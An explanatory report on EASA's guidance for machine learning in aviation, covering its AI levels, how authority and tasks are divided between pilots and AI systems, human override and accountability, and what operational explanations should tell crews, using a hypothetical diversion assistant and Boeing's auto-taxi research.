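# Human factors, operational explainability and human-AI teaming in EASA's guidance on AI

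## EASA's guidance on AI and the place of human factors in it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the safety rules for European civil aviation. Since 2021 it has published guidance for companies that want to put machine learning into safety-related aviation systems. A machine-learning program's behaviour comes from patterns in data, whereas conventional avionics software follows instructions that engineers wrote. Much of the guidance covers the software's data, training and testing. Another part covers the people who will work with the software. This part belongs to human factors, the discipline that studies how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they use equipment, and how designers should allow for that.

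EASA treats the people separately because "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", as it wrote in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The person also needs training, a clear responsibility, timely alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover when it fails.

### Who asks for approval, and for what

EASA's remit comes from Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, known as the Basic Regulation. EASA's first concept paper on AI, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), lists the fields its AI guidance applies to: airworthiness, air operations, air traffic management, maintenance, training, aerodromes and environmental protection. Approval covers different things in different fields. For an aircraft, it covers the product and its equipment. For air traffic control in 2021, the competent authority approved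 a service provider's whole change at once, including the hardware, software, procedures and staff, and there was no separate approval of equipment.

The applicant is the organisation that seeks approval and has to produce the evidence. The end user is the person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a maintenance engineer. Under EASA's first objective, CO-01, the applicant should list the end users with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training and skills. Those assumptions matter later because an explanation that suits one group of users may be useless to another.

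One example is an assistant that recommends a diversion airport. A diversion is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination, perhaps because of a technical fault, a closed runway or a passenger with chest pains. The assistant ranks the options based on the aircraft's position, fuel and condition, the weather, and the runways within reach, then shows the crew a recommendation. The pilots are its end users, and the avionics company that wants to install it is the applicant.

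This assistant is hypothetical, but developers are building similar systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists that EASA chose from 50 entries for a competition in September 2026. The system helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty while they decide. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still makes the decision.

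Only part of such an assistant would be AI. EASA's second concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), divides an AI-based system into conventional subsystems and at least one subsystem that contains AI. That subsystem contains an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded set of hardware and software that includes at least one machine-learning model and the ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In the diversion assistant, the ranking model would be in the constituent, while the airport database and the cockpit display would be ordinary avionics covered by existing guidance. The pilot uses the display and doesn't interact with the model directly, so human-factors questions have to be asked about the whole system.

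### Objectives, means of compliance and binding rules

An objective is a numbered statement of what the applicant should achieve. An anticipated means of compliance is EASA's provisional description of how to achieve it. Objective CO-02, for instance, is to identify the high-level tasks that each end user will perform with the system. Under the matching means of compliance, the applicant should describe those tasks at the level where human and system interact, rather than function by function, and document the list. For the diversion assistant, the task would be something like "choose an alternate airport" rather than "estimate the crosswind at Shannon".

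Neither is law. EASA presents the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. Binding requirements are in EU regulations. Below the regulations, EASA issues decisions that include certification specifications (technical standards for a type of product), acceptable means of compliance (ways of satisfying a rule that EASA has agreed to accept, though an applicant may propose another) and guidance material. EASA calls the concept paper's means of compliance "anticipated" because it expects to accept them one day but has not formally adopted them. It plans to fill them out using research, certification projects and industry standards that are still in preparation.

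An objective can nevertheless become binding on a particular company. EASA can bring the concept paper into a project through a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how the agency will handle an unusual point in that certification. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers, the second still a draft, through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the existing rules do not cover. The maker of a diversion assistant could therefore have to meet these objectives well before any general rule exists.

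### The documents and their present status

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. Four documents relevant to human factors have followed.

| Document | Date | Scope | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 01 | December 2021 | Systems that assist a human | Out of date since Issue 02 |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | 6 March 2024 | Adds systems that can act under a human's oversight | Last final version; not binding |
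| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for both kinds of system | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

The NPA is the first attempt to turn the guidance into regulatory text. According to EASA, it responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the general AI law of 2024, specifically its section on requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation so that those requirements apply to aviation through aviation's own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, makes Issue 02 the basis for it, so the new rules draw on the objectives in Issue 02.

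The same terms of reference divide the work into a general framework, its means of compliance and guidance, and then adaptations for the separate aviation domains. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that NPA 2025-07 is the first part of a two-stage proposal, and that the second stage will adapt the general text to individual domains. The NPA contains "detailed specifications", which EASA counts among its own decisions and lists separately from the fourteen numbered EU regulations that it also intends to amend. Adopting the NPA's text would therefore probably not oblige an aircraft maker to do anything until one of those regulations, or a special condition, made it apply.

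In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the NPA. Nothing seems to have superseded the NPA since then. The newest entries in EASA's list of consultations at the start of December include no second AI proposal.

Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper that EASA planned under its current roadmap. It covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws inferences from an explicit store of knowledge. It also covers operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). On 5 December 2026, EASA's page still called it "Proposed Issue 3". Applicants therefore have one final text, which is non-binding and almost three years old, and two newer drafts. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, showed this phase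 of guidance and rulemaking running until 2027.

### How explainability grew into human factors

EASA arranges the guidance in four "building blocks". In Issue 02 they are:

- trustworthiness analysis, in which the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, its security and its ethics;
- AI assurance, the evidence that the developers specified, trained and tested the system properly;
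- human factors for AI;
- AI safety risk mitigation, which deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "black box" of a model.

Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. How deeply they must apply the rest of the guidance depends on how critical the system is and on its AI level, which is EASA's grading of how far the system assists, works with or replaces a human.

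In Issue 01, the block later given to human factors was "AI explainability". EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. This information is called an explanation.

Different people need different information about an AI system. EASA points out that details of a model's inner workings could be very useful to a developer but mean nothing to an end user. An engineer wants to trace how inputs cause outputs, find where the model stops working and expose bias in the data. An accident investigator wants much the same, and may have months to look for it. A pilot with a sick passenger and forty minutes of spare fuel wants to know why the AI assistant prefers one airport to another and what it is likely to do next.

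EASA distinguishes development and post-operational explainability, which is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, from operational explainability, which is for end users. Issue 01 treated them in separate chapters of a single block. While writing objectives for systems that act alongside a human, EASA concluded that explanations were one part of a wider subject. Issue 02 therefore moved development explainability into AI assurance, next to the work on training and testing, and made operational explainability the first part of a new human-factors block. The human-factors chapter in Issue 02 runs to about 35 pages, compared with about nine for the chapter on operational explainability in Issue 01.

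The move makes sense. Suppose the diversion assistant gives an accurate six-paragraph explanation of its ranking while the crew is flying an emergency descent. More testing of the model would not reveal the problem, because the problem is the explanation's timing and form, which are matters of cockpit design.

The boundary between audiences depends on the task a person is doing, so job titles are a poor guide to it. EASA groups maintenance staff with safety investigators, as people who analyse what an AI application did in operation. But Issue 02 includes a use case in which AI looks for damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images, and an inspector who relied on its results during a check would be an end user. An applicant who sorted audiences by profession could easily give that inspector the wrong kind of explanation.

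The objectives for end users in Issue 02 fall into five families. EXP-10 to EXP-19 cover operational explainability, and HF-01 to HF-32 cover the other four: human-AI teaming, the means of interaction and style of interface, error management, and failure management. In the diversion assistant, the explainability objectives concern what the crew learns about the ranking. The teaming objectives concern how the pilots and the system divide the work and keep a shared view of the situation, while the interface objectives concern how they communicate, whether by speech, gesture or screen. Error management would apply if a pilot entered the wrong fuel figure, and failure management would apply if the system stopped giving recommendations partway across the Atlantic.

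Proposed Issue 03 appears to keep this structure and approach under a new name. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, reports that the block is called "human-centred design" and describes the same division between operational and development explainability. A blog post is weak evidence for the draft's exact wording.

### The limits on criticality

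EASA has also limited where developers may use machine learning at first. The limits are based on assurance levels, which set how rigorously a developer must build and check a component. The levels range from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

EASA anticipated a restriction at the top of the scale in Issue 01 and committed itself to limits in Issue 02. For supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer, EASA will initially accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, where the data have no such labels, it will accept only level D. Equivalent limits apply to the separate scales for air traffic management.

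EASA gives practical reasons for these limits. It has little experience with the guidance so far, and it cannot yet offer a means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The gaps are wider for unsupervised learning, for example in bounding a model's performance on unseen data. EASA also ruled out lowering the assurance level of any item inside an AI/ML constituent, and promised to revisit the limits as experience grows.

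According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would loosen the requirements by allowing a reduction of one level for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

Under Issue 02, a diversion assistant built on supervised learning could contain AI items at level C at most. Whether level C is enough depends on what happens when the assistant makes a bad recommendation. The applicant would presumably argue that two trained pilots will notice a short runway or approaching fog before they commit to the airport, and so will catch the error. That may well be true, but it is a claim about pilots, so testing the model alone cannot establish it.

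## How authority is divided between the human and the AI

The pilots' role alongside the system determines whether they are supposed to catch a bad recommendation. EASA grades this role with its AI levels, and the applicant classifies the system under objective CL-01. Issue 02 of EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines three levels, each split into A and B.

### Who decides and who acts

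Most of the levels differ in who makes the decision and who carries it out. EASA based the scheme on a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, who divided the work that automation can do into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

| Level | Who decides | Who carries out the action | End user's authority | Example from EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Human | Human | Full | A display that picks out nearby traffic |
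| 1B, assistance | Human, with options from the AI | Human | Full | A diversion assistant |
| 2A, cooperation | Human, or the AI under the human's direction | AI | Full | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B, collaboration | Human or AI, under the human's supervision | Whichever of them has the task | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | AI | AI | Limited, after an alert | One person on the ground supervising several drones |
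| 3B, non-supervised automation | AI | AI | None, as there is no end user | A fully autonomous flight |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. At Level 2A, the end user can cross-check every decision the system makes and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the end user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions fairly independently.

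A 2A system can therefore still make decisions. EASA's example is an automatic landing that reaches decision height, where the crew must either have the runway in sight or break off the approach. The system may decide to continue, and the pilot may still break off the approach.

The applicant should classify the system by the high-level tasks it shares with the end user, excluding tasks done by the human alone or by conventional software. Dividing the system into small functions could set the level too high because of an internal step that no pilot was meant to supervise. If several levels fit, the highest applies. The level is also static, so it reflects the most the system can do, even if a crew uses only the simpler functions on a given flight. In case of doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

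The diversion assistant is at Level 1B because the crew compares the options, picks an airport and flies there. If the maker added a button that loads the route to the chosen airport into the flight computer, the assistant's level would be unclear. EASA puts automatic execution of a human's decision in Level 2A, but it also states in a nearby note that automatic execution is possible at Level 1 and irrelevant to the classification. The tie-breaking rule would put the assistant at Level 2A, which seems heavy-handed for one button, although a wrongly loaded route is a more dangerous error than a wrongly ranked list.

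By September 2026, EASA was describing four levels. The new Level 0 covers AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. Software that cleans up sensor readings for another system would probably qualify.

The title of Level 2 has also changed, from "human-AI teaming" to "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the blog post on Proposed Issue 03, reports that "teaming" now refers only to Level 2B. This fits the definitions better, since a system that follows a fixed division of work is not really a teammate. The substance looks unchanged, since the system may still decide and act automatically and the human can still override it at any moment. EASA still used the old title when it opened the consultation on NPA 2025-07, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

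### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA gives "cooperation" and "collaboration" quite different meanings, though they are near-synonyms in ordinary English. In cooperation (Level 2A), the system helps the end user reach their own goal. The designer decides in advance who does what, and the system reports its decisions and actions. The user and the system don't need a shared view of the situation, and communication is secondary.

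In collaboration (Level 2B), the human and the system pursue a common goal, share their view of the situation, and can change strategy and redistribute tasks as they go, all of which requires good communication.

A cooperating diversion assistant would set up the approach only after the captain had chosen an airport. A collaborating assistant might point out that the chosen runway has just closed, propose another, and take over the radio while the captain talks to the cabin crew about a sick passenger.

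EASA uses two terms to describe the division of work. The allocation scheme is all the tasks that the human or the system could ever hold. The task allocation pattern is the set of tasks that each of them holds at a particular time. For a system that manages altitude, the scheme might include the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude, but nothing unrelated to altitude. The pattern can change during a flight while the scheme stays the same. In the cruise, the system might only monitor and adjust speed, while in the initial climb it might also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust.

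The scheme is fixed at both levels. At Level 2A, the pattern is predefined, so it can differ between climb and cruise only as the designer planned. At Level 2B, the pattern can change in response to events.

A task can pass from one team member to the other, but only one can hold it at a time. In EASA's example of a shared descent, the system manages the speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. EASA adds that the pilot "does not interfere with the management of the throttles". Read literally, that conflicts with the pilot's right to override the system at any time. The sensible reading is that the pilot normally leaves the throttles alone, and that taking hold of them takes the task back. The system then has to recognise the takeover and stop controlling the speed, or both will be controlling the throttles at once.

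### Changing the allocation, and asking for a cross-check

Under Objective HF-09, the applicant should design the system so that, during operation, it can modify the task allocation pattern, accept a modification, or both. EASA distinguishes large adjustments, such as a pilot telling the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight, from small ones, such as a pilot asking it to run a single check while the pilot is busy on the radio.

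In both examples the pilot assigns the tasks. But HF-09 also allows a system to change the allocation itself, which gives it much more authority because it then decides who makes which decisions. As a safeguard, EASA says the human and the system should both stay "in the loop of decisions" and be able to react to any adjustment. The applicant still has to work out the details of a handover. If the system gives the radio back and the pilot doesn't notice, nobody answers air traffic control. Human crews deal with this by saying aloud who has control and waiting for the reply, and a system that reassigns tasks would need an equally clear signal.

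Authority is harder to divide with Proxima, an imaginary virtual co-pilot that EASA uses to illustrate Level 2B, because a single rule about the pilot's consent can't cover every situation. Proxima monitors the only pilot of a large airliner through cameras and sensors, and it can detect high workload or incapacitation and adapt its support. An unconscious pilot can't override anything, so the system has to be able to take tasks without permission, but a conscious pilot whom it wrongly classifies as incapacitated has to be able to take them back.

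Under Objective HF-04, if operating procedures require someone to validate a decision the system has already made, the system should be able to request a cross-check from the end user. EASA borrows this from the two-person rule in cockpits and control rooms, where a colleague confirms certain actions before they happen. The rule catches errors and keeps the colleague aware of what is going on. The end user should get the information early enough to intervene, through a channel that isn't already busy. At Level 2A, EASA expects feedback that gives the end user a chance to double-check or veto any decision or action.

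HF-04 depends on procedures that airlines and air traffic services wrote for pairs of humans. When a machine replaces one of the two people, someone has to decide which cross-checks in those procedures still make sense and which new ones are needed, but the objective gives no method for doing this.

EASA uses an AI that lowers the landing gear as an example when it discusses the timing of explanations. The crew should know before the gear moves, because lowering it affects the aircraft's performance. EASA says the information goes to the crew "for acknowledgement or not", which leaves open what the system should do if the crew doesn't reply. If the system waits for an answer, an overloaded pilot who never replies could land with the gear up. If it treats silence as consent, it could add a lot of drag while a pilot is gliding towards a runway after losing both engines. The applicant would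 need to choose a default for each situation and test it with crews.

The gear example also shows that it is hard to tell the level from the action alone. A system fits Level 2A if it lowers the gear when the pilot asks, or at a preset point with the option for the pilot to cancel. It looks more like Level 2B if it chooses the moment based on its own assessment of the situation, as part of a changing division of work.

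### The Boeing auto-taxi system

Boeing is researching a system that drives an airliner between the gate and the runway, and is working with EASA on how the guidance would apply. It presented the work at EASA's AI conference in August 2025 (EASA, 2025). The system is experimental, but the use case in Issue 02 describes it in enough detail to test the levels.

The auto-taxi system listens to the radio for the flight's designator, receives the taxi clearance from ground control and plans a route. The crew confirms the route and switches the system on. The system then controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. It detects obstacles with lidar (laser ranging) and stops for them, follows them or goes around them. The pilot who would normally steer monitors the system instead, and can override it or switch it off.

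Boeing classifies the auto-taxi system as Level 2A because it controls the aircraft, which makes it more than an adviser, but does not trade tasks with the crew. Readbacks complicate this classification. Pilots repeat a clearance to the controller so that the controller can catch anything they misheard, and the auto-taxi system does this without a human's approval. Boeing concedes that this gives the system some authority, which would match Level 2B. But it argues that a system should get the level it most closely resembles, even if it has one or a few features of a higher level.

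That contradicts EASA's rule, about 150 pages earlier in the same document, that the highest applicable level counts, and EASA does not reconcile the two.

A better defence of Level 2A is that the auto-taxi system doesn't fully meet EASA's description of 2B. EASA describes a 2B system as one that can take over some authority, share situation awareness and readjust the allocation of tasks. The auto-taxi system takes some authority but can't readjust the allocation. The 2B label would also bring in objectives that EASA wrote for collaboration, such as proposing alternatives and arguing for them, which would be of little use during taxiing. The case suggests that EASA has tied the authority a system holds to the way it works with people, although the two can vary independently.

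The readback is the one step the crew can't override, though it may be a small matter. A pilot can brake if the aircraft swings too wide around a baggage cart, but once the system has transmitted a readback, the pilot can only correct it and hope that the controller hears the correction. It is less clear whether the pilot must approve changes of route. In Boeing's list of responsibilities, the system asks the pilot to approve a route before following it. In the worked example, however, ground control changes the clearance, and the system adjusts the route and reads the clearance back with no mention of a second approval. Requiring the crew to press a button before each readback and each new route would restore their full authority, but it would take a few seconds on a busy frequency.

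### From override to accountability

At Level 2, EASA holds, the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations", and the arrangements for accountability are the same as in current practice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The end user can monitor every task allocated to the system.
2. The end user can intervene in every decision or action of the system, at any time.
3. The system therefore keeps its share of authority only as long as the end user lets it.
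4. A person who can oversee and override an operation is accountable for it.
5. So the end user remains accountable, as pilots and controllers are today.

EASA never states the fourth step, but the conclusion depends on it. That step is plausible only if "can override" means that the person has a real chance to notice the problem, understand it and act, which a disconnect button alone does not guarantee.

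Most obviously, the human may have too little time to decide whether to override the AI. An AI might detect another aircraft on a collision course, announce a climbing turn and begin it two seconds later unless the pilot objects. Two seconds may be enough to press a button, but hardly enough to hear the announcement, find the other aircraft and decide whether the turn is a mistake before pressing it. The pilot could still interrupt the turn after it starts, which would satisfy the words "at any time", but stopping halfway through an avoidance manoeuvre could be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting it.

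Under HF-04, the time to intervene should suit the amount of information and how critical the action is, and the two-second warning is almost certainly too short. EASA accepts elsewhere that a real-time explanation brings no benefit in a time-critical situation, so the pilot would also have to judge the manoeuvre without being given reasons for it. The pilot could approve it in advance by switching on the function before the flight, knowing exactly when it will act, but that would be meaningful consent to a rule rather than oversight of the particular turn. A system like this seems closer to Level 3A, where the human has limited power to override and can use it only after an alert. Issue 02 contains no objectives for Level 3, so an applicant who classified the system at that level would find no guidance there.

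Attention can run short even when there is plenty of time. Boeing expects auto-taxi to reduce the crew's workload because one pilot monitors instead of steering, but people aren't very good at monitoring a system that is nearly always right. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on making human oversight of AI legally enforceable, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Reading scans differs greatly from monitoring an aircraft on a taxiway, and the figure is a share of errors rather than an error rate. Still, the experiment shows that trained people who can disagree with a machine often fail to do so.

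Finally, the human may lack the information to check the AI's output independently. When an automatic landing continues below decision height, the pilot can look out of the window and judge it. But a captain who receives a diversion recommendation based on a weather model may have nothing to check it against except other pages of the same system. The captain can still reject the recommendation but has no good reason to, so the override won't catch many errors.

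In its August 2025 paper *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case of automation that sidelined pilots' judgement and left them without adequate information. It also warns that pilots sometimes take the blame for failures in the wider system. If EASA's fourth step fails in practice but the law still assumes it works, pilots will be accountable for events they had no real power to change.

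### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when something is wrong, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a stop in a safe state.

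EASA's Level 2 provides for human monitoring and override, but Article 14 is more explicit about what the person needs to do both. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles humans can play while an AI system runs, defines an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and able to monitor consciously and intervene to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who merely rubber-stamps the system's outputs is part of the process but does not oversee it. By that standard, a cross-check under HF-04 in which pilots always approve the system's output would not count as oversight.

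The requirement to stop in a safe state is hard to apply in flight. The auto-taxi system can stop the aircraft, but switching off a system that is managing an approach hands a moving aircraft to a pilot who may not be ready. The closest thing to a safe state in the air is an aircraft that the pilot can fly, with a pilot who knows what the aircraft is doing.

Article 14 of the AI Act is among the requirements that reach aviation through EASA's rulemaking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI, until August 2028 for regulated products. Aircraft makers have more reason to watch EASA's timetable than the Act's.

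### The pilots' position and the case for more authority

The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want a stricter division than EASA's. In their joint paper from December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they accept AI as a support tool on several conditions. The AI should present options, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot chooses an option, or none, initiates any action, and can override any automation that uses the AI's output.

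The diversion assistant would pass. A version that loads the route after the captain presses a button would perhaps pass too, because the captain still chooses the route and initiates the loading. The auto-taxi system would fail when it reads back a clearance or steers around an obstacle on its own, and Level 2B would be ruled out. Read strictly, the position even rules out a system that suggests a single radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend, which EASA places at Level 1B.

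ECA and IFALPA's main argument is that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff are accountable for outcomes, they must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. If a pilot shares decisions with a system, it may become unclear who is liable, and people may act in ways that shift liability away from themselves. For example, a captain might follow a seemingly wrong recommendation because doing so would be easier to defend at an inquiry. This is a good argument against sharing authority vaguely, but a weaker one against giving a system a narrow, well-defined power to act, because airlines and regulators could settle in advance who is responsible for what.

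The case for giving AI more authority rests partly on speed. EASA notes that a system can collect and combine data far faster than a person and could form a more detailed picture of the situation. If a collision is seconds away, or the only pilot has collapsed, people could die if the system has to wait for human approval. EASA also wrote in 2026 that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, in some cases one that conventional methods could not achieve. These arguments support handing over only particular tasks where the applicant can show that the system does better alone than with a human veto.

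Money is another motive. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes two decades of research into replacing one of an airliner's two pilots with an AI to cut costs and ease a pilot shortage. It also reports experts' warnings against doing so. The savings might justify the research, but they don't show that dividing authority this way is safe.

Aviation professionals seem divided on AI. In an EASA survey on eight hypothetical uses, average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, yet about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Accountability was among their main concerns. They also worried that people would lose their skills, which matters for override because a pilot who rarely performs a task will be worse at taking it back.

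### Oversight at Level 3

At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act. Under Issue 02, the human at Level 3A monitors remotely and can override selected decisions after an alert, when safety or security requires it. At Level 3B no end user takes part. EASA acknowledged that this transfer of authority would require reassessing accountability and left that for later guidance.

EASA extended proposed Issue 03 to operations with a remote or absent human. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post, says the draft has a form of oversight for each case. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. The post adds that EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14.

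A remote operator supervising six drones can't monitor each one closely, so oversight depends on the system detecting its own errors and alerting the operator. The errors that matter most are those the system fails to detect, because the operator gets no alert. An independent monitor that triggers the alert would help, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the system.

Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires oversight by natural persons, because the overseer is a second machine. That machine might well catch more errors than a tired human would, and it may be the only workable safeguard for a flight with no pilot. EASA could argue that humans oversee the operation at another point, for instance by deciding where the system may fly and withdrawing it when its record gets worse.

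*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, describes something similar for air traffic control. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI's performance, compare notes across sectors to find common errors, and decide in which situations to use it. Developers study the log of accepted and rejected recommendations. This kind of oversight can improve how future flights are handled, but it can't fix a problem with a current flight.

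None of this establishes who is responsible for a Level 3 decision. In September 2026, EASA suggested questions for other aviation authorities to put to applicants, including who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

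## What the AI must explain to its users, and when

A captain can overrule a bad recommendation only after noticing it is bad, and much of the evidence for that has to come from the system itself. EASA covers this evidence in objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19, which deal with five attributes of an explanation (understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity) and with the warnings a user should get when the system is outside its limits.

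Users need explanations from Level 1B upward. EASA asks for nothing special at Level 1A, because a system at that level, such as a better traffic display, leaves the pilot's work largely unchanged. At Level 1B the pilot needs reasons to turn the system's output into a decision. At Level 2B the pilot also needs them to negotiate with the system, and at Level 3A to judge whether to override it. EASA expects users to see less of the logic behind decisions as systems make more of them, and it wants explanations to make up for that.

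These objectives come from Issue 02, and Proposed Issue 03 appears to keep their approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on NPA 2025-07, reports that EASA also names explainability as a key element of those draft rules. The wording of Issue 02 is therefore still the best guide to what an applicant would have to show.

### What makes an explanation useful

Under EXP-10, the applicant should determine how much explanation is needed for each output that matters to the user's task. For the diversion assistant, the ranking of airports needs reasons, the estimate of fuel on landing needs a definition more than a reason, and a "runway closed" flag needs a source and a time.

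EXP-12 sets the test for relevance: the user should be able to use the explanation to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. That is stricter than it looks, since an explanation that merely reassures the crew would fail. EASA suggests what an explanation could contain:

- the goal behind the decision
- the assumptions and context of the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning, such as the weight it gives each factor
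- the circumstances it took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Pilots seem to care about some of these far more than others. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a diversion assistant on a tablet and tested it with 32 professional pilots in an Airbus A320 simulation. Afterwards, 17 of the pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve that an airliner should still have on landing, and whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Only four asked how the system weighted its criteria, and three asked why it had recommended a particular airport.

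The low figure for "why" may be partly because the tablet already marked doubtful values in yellow and unacceptable ones in red, so many pilots could see a reason without asking. Still, the questions about fuel and flying time were about what the numbers meant, and explaining how the ranking model works internally would not answer them.

EXP-11 requires explanations to be presented in a clear and unambiguous form. EASA's means of compliance adds that users should perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task and be able to act on it. Colour alone can make an explanation misleading. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the tablet showed a slightly wet runway in red. Pilots without the coloured hints dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many of those with the hints found the red hard to ignore, even though they too judged the runway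 acceptable. The text was accurate, but the colour made a harmless condition look like a reason to go elsewhere.

### Calm cruise, and smoke in the cabin

EASA uses "level of abstraction" to mean the amount of detail in an explanation. Under EXP-13, the applicant should set this level according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. A long explanation may give a fuller understanding but takes more time and attention, while a very short one may leave the user puzzled.

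Suppose an airliner bound for Dublin is cruising south of Ireland when a power failure closes Dublin for the afternoon. The crew has plenty of fuel and nothing else is wrong. The diversion assistant might show this:

> **Shannon is recommended** for a safe landing with onward transport to Dublin. It is 34 minutes away, and landing fuel would be 4.1 tonnes, including final reserve. The runway is dry and 3,200 metres long, with an 11-knot crosswind. Cork is 12 minutes nearer but has a shorter runway, a 19-knot crosswind and no company ground staff. Crosswind and runway length counted most in this recommendation, which uses airport weather reported at 14:00. Parking space and other diverting flights were not considered.

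Five minutes later, before the aircraft has turned towards Shannon, the cabin crew reports smoke. The pilots put on oxygen masks, start a checklist and call air traffic control. One of them selects "smoke" on the assistant, and the display changes:

> **Cork. Land soonest: 16 minutes.**
>
> Runway long enough. Crosswind 19 knots, within limits.

| Content that EASA suggests | Calm cruise | Smoke in the cabin |
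|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes | Yes, in two words |
| Context | Time, fuel, runway, wind and what the ranking leaves out | Time, runway and wind |
| Reasoning and weights | One line | No |
| Trade-offs | Shannon against Cork | No |
| Sources | Time of the weather reports | Only if the data are old or conflicting |
| Training background | Left to pilot training | Left to pilot training |

Stating the goal matters more in the second message than in the first, because the crew had been expecting Shannon. "Land soonest" explains the switch to Cork and lets the pilots check that the assistant is now pursuing the same goal as they are. The second message can omit the weights, because a crew fighting a fire doesn't need to know how much runway length counted. It can also omit the trade-off, because ground staff and onward transport no longer matter in the emergency.

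An applicant would need a way to decide how short an explanation must be. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, set a reading time for each level of detail in an assistant that proposes the order in which aircraft use the single runway at Alicante. Controllers should absorb the overview in under five seconds, a change to the order and its main reason in under ten, and the data behind the change in under a minute. A log for debriefing after the shift can take up to five minutes. The team had tried out these design targets only in early sessions with simple prototypes, but they give an applicant a measurable standard for "concise". The smoke message above takes three or four seconds to read and the cruise message perhaps twenty.

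EXP-14 concerns who sets the level of detail in an explanation. EASA describes three possibilities: the designer fixes a default, the user chooses a setting beforehand, or the system adapts to the situation within limits set during design. The smoke message depends on the third, because a pilot wearing a mask should not have to open a settings menu.

EASA includes trust among its factors, reasoning that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail, while a doubtful one may ask for more. This is a reasonably accurate description of people, but using it as a design rule would give the least evidence to the pilots least inclined to check. An applicant would do better to base the minimum level of detail on what the crew needs to spot an error, and let doubtful pilots ask for more.

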